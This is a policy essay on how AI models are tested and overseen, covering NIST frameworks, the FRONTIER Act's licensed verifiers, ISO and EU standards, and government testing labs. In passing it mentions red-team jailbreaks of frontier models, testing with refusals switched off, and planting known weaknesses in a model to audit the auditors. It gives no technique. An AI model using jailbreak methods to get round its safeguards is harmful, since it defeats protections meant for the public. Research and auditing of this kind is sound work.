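Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes a safe harbour. Companies have a defence if they find their own violations through an internal review and substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to its risk framework, or with another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the latest version, NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in the Texas legislature.

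Courts can use a document even if no law mentions it. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in its summary, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, that one of NIST's drafts, on AI and cybersecurity, could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A company that suffered a breach might then have to explain why it had ignored the draft's advice.

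Government purchasing has the longest record of making voluntary standards binding. In 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive government information. NIST couldn't make anyone follow it, but the Defense Department wrote it into contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. Suppliers later had to score themselves from −203 to 110 on its 110 requirements.

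In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government. The department has since begun phasing in a programme that requires many suppliers to hire an accredited outside assessor.

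Outside assessment became compulsory about ten years after NIST published SP 800-171, and the government added the assessors because it couldn't rely on companies' own scores. This progression was possible because SP 800-171 lists specific things to check, such as whether staff log in with more than a password. It would be much harder to show that a company's score on the AI risk framework was false.

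NIST's newer testing guides could follow a similar path. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to support AI evaluations during procurement by the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. Illinois law requires auditors to follow best practices but doesn't name any. A final version of AI 800-2 would be an obvious candidate for the parts of an audit that use benchmarks, and an auditor who ignored it might have trouble defending their work.

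### Two bills with different regulators

In the summer of 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced two plans for federal oversight, seven weeks apart. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, would have had CAISI license private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft's oversight provisions, gives that power to someone else.

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
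|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who appoints that person | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No sum authorised; narrow power to charge fees |
| Hiring | Technical experts on up to the vice president's salary | No special powers |
| Whom the verifiers assess | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Only the very large developers |
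| CAISI's part | Measurement, guidance and licensing | The bill doesn't mention CAISI |

Under the June draft, CAISI would have set qualifications for verifiers, disciplined them, read their reports and referred violations to the attorney general. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the audit rules would have lapsed after three years. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that CAISI's director could have ordered an extra audit, for instance after a safety incident.

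The draft didn't fit easily with White House policy. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that in March 2026 the administration had told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Expanding CAISI at least avoided creating a new agency. The new Under Secretary's office looks more like the body the administration had said it didn't want, although it would sit within an existing department.

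The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives creates this office in a single line of its definitions section. The 180-day deadline for minimum framework requirements also applies to the rules for licensing verifiers and the criteria for when a change to a model or framework is significant. Somebody would first have to choose the Under Secretary and hire a staff. The bill doesn't require Senate confirmation for this position, though other under secretaries in the department need it.

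FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, answers that private specialists would supply most of the expertise, leaving the department to set licensing criteria and step in when danger is imminent. The office would then need fewer staff. But before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of a verifier's plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An office without its own experts would have to take the applicant's word for much of the plan's adequacy, or rely on the expert panels that the bill allows. Congress could still add money and hiring powers, and it would be a mistake to pass the bill without them.

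### Should the same body measure and regulate?

There is a good argument for keeping CAISI out of licensing, even if the new office is badly designed. Developers show CAISI unreleased models because it can't punish them. If the same staff could fine a company or block its auditor, the company's lawyers would probably review every answer before CAISI saw it.

A licensing body also has an incentive to defend its decisions. If CAISI licensed a verifier and later found that the verifier's tests missed dangerous abilities, publishing that finding would expose CAISI's mistake. A separate laboratory would have less reason to withhold the finding.

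NIST's investigations of building failures are an example of this separation. By law, nobody may use its reports as evidence in a damages suit, so engineers can talk to investigators more freely. After the World Trade Center collapsed, NIST's recommendations contributed to changes in model building codes, including a requirement for an extra stairway in very tall buildings. States and cities then decided whether to adopt the codes.

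The June draft tried to combine the two roles, which created a possible conflict. It would have barred governments from regulating companies on the basis of information those companies gave CAISI. But it would also have required CAISI to receive audit reports and pass evidence of violations to the attorney general. Read literally, the ban might have stopped prosecutors from using that evidence.

One argument for combining the roles is that regulators make poor decisions when they don't understand the technology. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for checking it, and a licensing office without a laboratory could be in the same position. Keeping CAISI powerless hasn't protected its independence, since its staff now answer informally to the White House. There are also too few frontier AI experts to staff two federal offices easily.

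Keeping CAISI separate from the regulator still seems better, provided the regulator has a legal right to ask CAISI for tests and a duty to consider the results. Congress could create this separation by passing both bills now before it. The House Science Committee (2026) text would make CAISI a permanent centre, and the FRONTIER Act would establish the regulator. Neither bill yet explains how the two bodies would work together.

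### What an ISO certificate covers

Most technical standards come from committees rather than governments. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. National standards bodies send experts, who draft a text and revise it until most of those bodies approve. ISO and IEC then sell the finished standard. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

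ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where training data came from. The organisation may leave out controls that don't apply if it explains why.

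To get certified, a company hires a certification body. Auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and check samples of records to see whether people follow the documented procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies against such rules. This narrow kind of AI audit therefore already has a working accreditation system, which Illinois will lack for its frontier audits.

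Suppose Norvale gets a certificate. It has a policy on biological risk, a manager responsible for it, yearly internal audits, and records for the 200 questions. The certifier might ask how Norvale knows that its test gives valid results, because under the standard an organisation should consider this. But the standard includes no method for testing knowledge of biological weapons, and an auditor trained in management systems may not realise that refusals make the scores meaningless.

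A certificate therefore doesn't show how dangerous or accurate a model is. It may also cover only part of a company, since the company decides which products and offices to include. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. That certificate wasn't designed to warn customers about jailbreaks, so it couldn't have warned them about the one that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

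A hospital choosing between two small suppliers can still learn from the certificate that the certified one probably keeps records and has somebody to call when the software fails. But the hospital should also ask for test results on patients like its own.

### European standards with legal force

The European Union gives committee standards a much stronger legal effect. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define that level for each product. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details.

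The Commission asks the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their joint AI committee drafts it, national bodies collect public comments and vote, and the Commission checks whether the text meets the Act's requirements. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard.

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. If the ten-person company that sells hiring software showed that it had followed the standard on data quality, a regulator would have to accept that it met the matching requirement unless the regulator could prove otherwise. The company may use another method, but must then prove that it meets the Act. Few small companies could afford to do that, so most will treat the voluntary standard as compulsory.

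The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give this presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations manage AI according to their own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European committee has therefore been writing a separate standard on quality management.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on drafts that had already won enough support. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

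The delay is partly understandable. A standard for electric plugs can build on a century of experience, but the AI committee had to work out what human oversight means for systems used in hiring, border control and exam marking. It also needed agreement from volunteers in many countries, who had other jobs. Even so, companies had to prepare for a law without knowing how regulators would interpret it.

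If the committees refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce inadequate standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself after consulting experts. Companies that follow these also get a presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good. This gives the committees a reason to hurry, but the Commission would need its own experts to write the specifications, and it asked the committees partly because it has too few experts.

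Developers of general-purpose models can use the voluntary code of practice to show compliance until harmonised standards for those models exist. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, much faster than the standards committees work, with comments from about a thousand participants. But signing the code doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity.

### Which job suits which body?

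| | NIST | ISO and IEC committees | European committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on measurement; few frontier AI specialists | Broad, especially on management and software | Similar, with more knowledge of EU law |
| Speed | Drafts within months | Often about three years | More than three years for the AI Act |
| Openness | Free documents; anyone can comment | Experts join through national bodies; readers pay | Public comments through national bodies |
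| Industry influence | Through comments and testing agreements | Through the experts whom companies pay to attend | Through the same kind of experts |
| Legitimacy | Answers to an elected government, which can interfere | Agreement among private experts | The Commission requests and checks the standards |

Companies influence all three, but most strongly in committees. Members usually aren't paid for their work, and meetings go on for years. A large developer can assign several employees to them, while a charity for people harmed by hiring software may not be able to spare one. The companies' experts often know the technology best, so excluding them would make the standards worse. Paying for independent researchers and public interest groups to attend would help, as would publishing who proposed each major change.

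The EU's Court of Justice has partly addressed the problem of openness. It ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. It would be strange if the owner of a small company had to buy the rules that a regulator will apply to her.

Legitimacy matters most when a standard sets an acceptable level of harm. Engineers can work out how to measure whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap the law should tolerate. A committee that agrees on a number may just be choosing one that its members' employers can easily achieve.

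Several bodies could share the work behind the limit on missed tumours discussed at the start of this subject. NIST could specify how many scans an auditor needs and how to report the uncertainty. An ISO committee could specify which records a supplier keeps and how it handles complaints. But the 5 percent limit itself should come from a regulator or a legislature, after doctors and patients have had a chance to argue about it.

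## Should government license private verifiers or do the testing itself?

A legislature can decide that a model may miss at most 5 percent of tumours, but somebody still has to check each model against that limit. The government could employ the testers itself. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes instead that the government license private firms and make developers hire them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first published the idea in 2019.

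### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark argue that officials know too little about AI to write detailed technical rules and keep them current. But Hadfield and Clark also want to avoid leaving the rules to industry committees, because unelected people would then decide how much harm is acceptable.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the required outcome, and private regulators compete over how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might search driving data for risky behaviour, while another might require changes to the cars' software. Every car company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. Regulators compete on price and convenience but, at least in theory, not on leniency, because the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients' cars crash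 too often.

China has gone further towards specifying the test. Its standard for generative AI requires developers to write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. When tested on a sample from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first and at most 5 percent of the second. Any auditor could apply that rule, but developers can make the test easy because they write the questions.

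Frontier models have no accident rate to measure. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a group of experts license red-teaming firms under the general principle that a firm's work must justify "high confidence" that attackers can't use a model to help them make dangerous toxins. The experts would review the firms often and decide what counts as high confidence, so in this hardest case the outcome the government requires would at first be a matter of expert opinion.

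### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives applies this idea to the largest developers. A firm that wants a licence as an independent verification organisation must submit a plan to the new Under Secretary of Commerce. The plan states which benchmarks and methods the firm will use, how it will keep them up to date, who will do the work, and how it will prescribe repairs and check them. The firm must also show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding, and review its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

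A licensed verifier may hire specialists for part of an assessment but remains responsible for all of it. This would let a small group of biologists contribute without running an audit firm.

The developer must give the verifier prompt access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer may impose security rules if they are "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets, and the verifier must report anything that limited its work. Reports are due at least every six months. If a verifier learns between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

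A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million a day.

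The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence on finding that:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work;
- a change has compromised its independence from the industry;
- a model it verified falls short of the required level of risk mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete; or
- it broke its duties under the Act.

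A verifier can keep its licence after a model it verified falls short if the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't make. This rule is fair, but it encourages verifiers to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

The bill has two gaps. First, companies do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses one with room for clients, so an official who opposed the system could delay it indefinitely by licensing nobody. Second, the bill lists fines for refusing access or missing a report but none for ignoring a verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations might cover this, since they must address when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom, a non-profit that wrote model legislation for licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix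 weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Each verifier writes part of the standard

Suppose Norvale grows into the top tier and can choose between two licensed verifiers. One has virologists question each model with its refusals switched off. The other measures how much the model helps biology students plan a laboratory task. Both methods are defensible, but they could give different results for the same model, and Norvale can find out which is easier to pass before choosing.

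The verifiers would therefore write much of the standard, with the Under Secretary's approval. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to require every verifier to switch off refusals. More detailed requirements would make the verifiers' results easier to compare, but they would leave less room for competing methods, and the Under Secretary's office would need more experts to write them.

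### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

All verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will help medical researchers save about 1,000 lives a year. One verifier estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will use it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 100 lives a year, so the model passes. Another puts the chance at 1 in 500, which makes the expected loss 2,000 lives a year, so the model fails.

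Experience can't show which verifier is right. Even if the risk never changed, it would take about 30,000 years without an epidemic to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of one was below 1 in 10,000.

The benefits are also uncertain. If a rival's model would save 950 of the same 1,000 people, the new model saves only 50 more lives a year, fewer than the 100 deaths the first verifier expects it to cause. The bill doesn't specify whether to count the total benefit or the extra benefit.

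It is more specific about risk. A verifier would ignore dangerous information that is publicly available in similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same information. The verifier would also ignore risks from lawful activity by the federal government, including dangerous military uses.

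Testing can inform some of these estimates, but CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. How much risk a benefit can justify is also a political choice, which Hadfield and Clark's own theory would leave to the government.

Congress or the Under Secretary could make the verifiers' job easier by setting narrower outcomes. A rule might, for instance, allow a model to raise a novice's success rate on certain laboratory tasks by at most 5 percentage points. Verifiers could compete to measure that increase cheaply and accurately. People could dispute the limit, but voters would know who had set it.

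### Why supporters want licensed verifiers

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Licensed verifiers could replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress, and the government could remove a verifier that failed to keep up. This is a strong argument against writing test methods into law.

Fathom also thinks disclosure laws leave developers "grading their own homework". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by one of Fathom's leaders, compares verification to an independent crash test. But crash testers run the same tests on every car, while each verifier would design its own tests.

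Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that supports the bill, expects a market for verifiers to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government institutes. He argues that no developer would want a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. He is probably right, but a developer might be happy with one that is fast, competent and lenient. The system would therefore depend on verifiers staying strict for fear of losing their licences.

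An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) adds that insurers can't price catastrophic AI risks today because they have no trusted outside assessments. Verifiers' reports could give them a starting point.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI had already proposed yearly compliance audits in a June document quoted by longform.social. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the audits and other main requirements in OpenAI's plan relied on methods "that do not yet exist". OpenAI's support makes it harder for opponents to call mandatory audits hostile to the industry, although the company has committed to little by endorsing only parts of the bill.

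### Lenient, untested and scarce

Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid auditors who filed false reports. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key flaw and proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers could lose their own money if they assess a developer wrongly. But policies cap what insurers pay out, so insurance is a weak defence against the largest disasters. It would be simpler to amend the bill to assign each developer a licensed verifier by lottery.

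Hadfield and Clark's answer to lenient regulators is to measure results and revoke licences. That works for car accidents, which happen every day, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a lenient verifier approves models that each have a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, while a strict verifier keeps the chance to 1 in 2,000. Each has four clients with one model each. After ten years, the chance that a verifier's clients have caused no catastrophe is:

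- lenient verifier: 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82 percent;
- strict verifier: 0.9995⁴⁰, or about 98 percent.

Both verifiers will probably have perfect records, even though one allows ten times as much risk.

The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified has inadequate safeguards, even if no catastrophe has occurred. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. But another licensed verifier would carry out that assessment, so the government would be relying on one private firm to check another.

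Victims couldn't do much to discipline verifiers either, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few small evaluators would risk taking the job. But Hadfield and Clark themselves warn about the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were also shielded from liability for their errors, though they had no formal government oversight and licensed verifiers would have a supervisor.

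The shortage of firms may be the hardest problem. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among private regulators is difficult to sustain when only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must fear losing them. If there were only two verifiers, the Under Secretary might tolerate poor work rather than revoke a licence.

A small market also removes one of the main advantages of licensing. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. With perhaps four developers and three verifiers, licensing would save the government almost no work. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence, so Congress would at least learn of a shortage.

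A pilot in Connecticut may produce some early evidence. AI Frontiers describes how the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them.

### Anthropic's draft: evaluators without a licence

In June 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). A confidential draft bill it gave members of Congress, which Politico published in October, is more cautious.

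Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would only require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, adds that a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model.

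Anthropic told Politico that the draft represents its June proposals. But the June framework listed AI-accelerated AI development among the catastrophic risks, and the draft doesn't make it a ground for blocking a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. The second criticism also partly applies to the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the act's emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary's order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and courts would review it later, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first.

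There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a court could prevent a politically motivated ban. In June, the government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. Registration would be quicker to set up than licensing, and no official could block the system by refusing licences.

But registration alone gives the government little control over quality. Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm with a poor plan would not get a licence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

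### The case for government testers

Government testers don't need a developer to hire them again. They can work with classified information about weapons, which few private evaluators are allowed to see, and a law can give them the power to demand access. They can also be very good, as the UK's AI Security Institute showed with its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined who audits nine American industries and activities, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. They divided each audit into designing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies did more of this work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. For radio devices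 in telecommunications, by contrast, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses the auditors.

Advanced AI resembles the first group on most of these points. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They think private firms, under public supervision, could more efficiently check governance and security and run tests that need only a model's answers.

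The study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure which division prevents more harm. Aviation counts as an industry with heavy public involvement, yet the FAA approved the 737 MAX. The study is better evidence that governments usually do the most dangerous work themselves than that they do it well.

Capacity is the main obstacle to the government doing the testing itself. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees, far more than CAISI's budget would cover. AI companies also pay far more than the government. Licensing private verifiers would reduce this problem but not remove it, since officials would still need their own experts to supervise them, as Hadfield and Clark accept.

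They also doubt that public employees will invent good testing technology, since governments avoid financial risk and can't offer the rewards of a successful start-up. But the UK institute built Inspect, a free software tool for running evaluations that many outside researchers now use.

Political pressure is a more serious concern in the United States, where CAISI's staff now answer informally to the White House. A government tester doesn't depend on clients, but it may face pressure from a president who wants American companies to win or a defence department that wants to buy the model. Private verifiers would still depend on a political appointee for their licences, but an official would find it harder to influence several firms discreetly than one office.

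One bill would put testing in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and already handle classified work. Biometric Update reports that developers would have to take part in the testing before releasing a model, even as open source, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department's testers would have to use jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expect from attackers. Where feasible, the department would also arrange outside assessments and blind evaluations. This would avoid the problem of developers choosing lenient testers, but only if Congress paid for enough staff. Otherwise models would wait in a queue, or officials would approve them after a superficial check.

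### Mixed designs

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the government examine every major developer from the start. Officials would test models and judge whether each safety framework was adequate. They could add accredited private verifiers later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. This order makes sense because officials who had done the work themselves would be better judges of the firms they accredited. However, the scheme would at first depend on an agency that can't yet do this work.

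Third Way, a think tank, wants either CAISI or licensed verifiers to carry out mandatory checks before release. It considers a properly funded CAISI essential to both options. King agrees that Congress should invest heavily in CAISI but would leave licensing to other officials.

| Design | Who tests | What private testers need | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | A licence | The Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order |
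| Anthropic's October draft | Private evaluators | Registration | A federal judge decides |
| Energy Department bill | The department, with outside help where feasible | An arrangement with the department | Developers may not release a model without taking part |
| ARI's proposal | The government, perhaps with private verifiers later | Government accreditation | The government imposes all binding consequences |

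None of these designs is close to becoming law. Semafor described a different Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and its sponsors had not released the text.

The best division of work probably follows Stein and colleagues. Private firms would check records, security and ordinary model behaviour, while a government laboratory would run the tests that need classified knowledge or deep access to a model. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the laboratory could start with one or two dangers, such as biological weapons, instead of waiting until it had hundreds of staff.

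The laboratory could also test the verifiers. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could try to break into drones to see whether a private regulator's procedures work. For frontier models, the laboratory could plant 20 known weaknesses in a model and ask each verifier to find them. If one found 16 and another found 6, the Under Secretary would have a reason to act against the second without waiting for a catastrophe. Verifiers might recognise the test and assign their best people to it, so the scores would probably overstate their usual performance, but a verifier that still found only 6 would have difficulty defending its licence.
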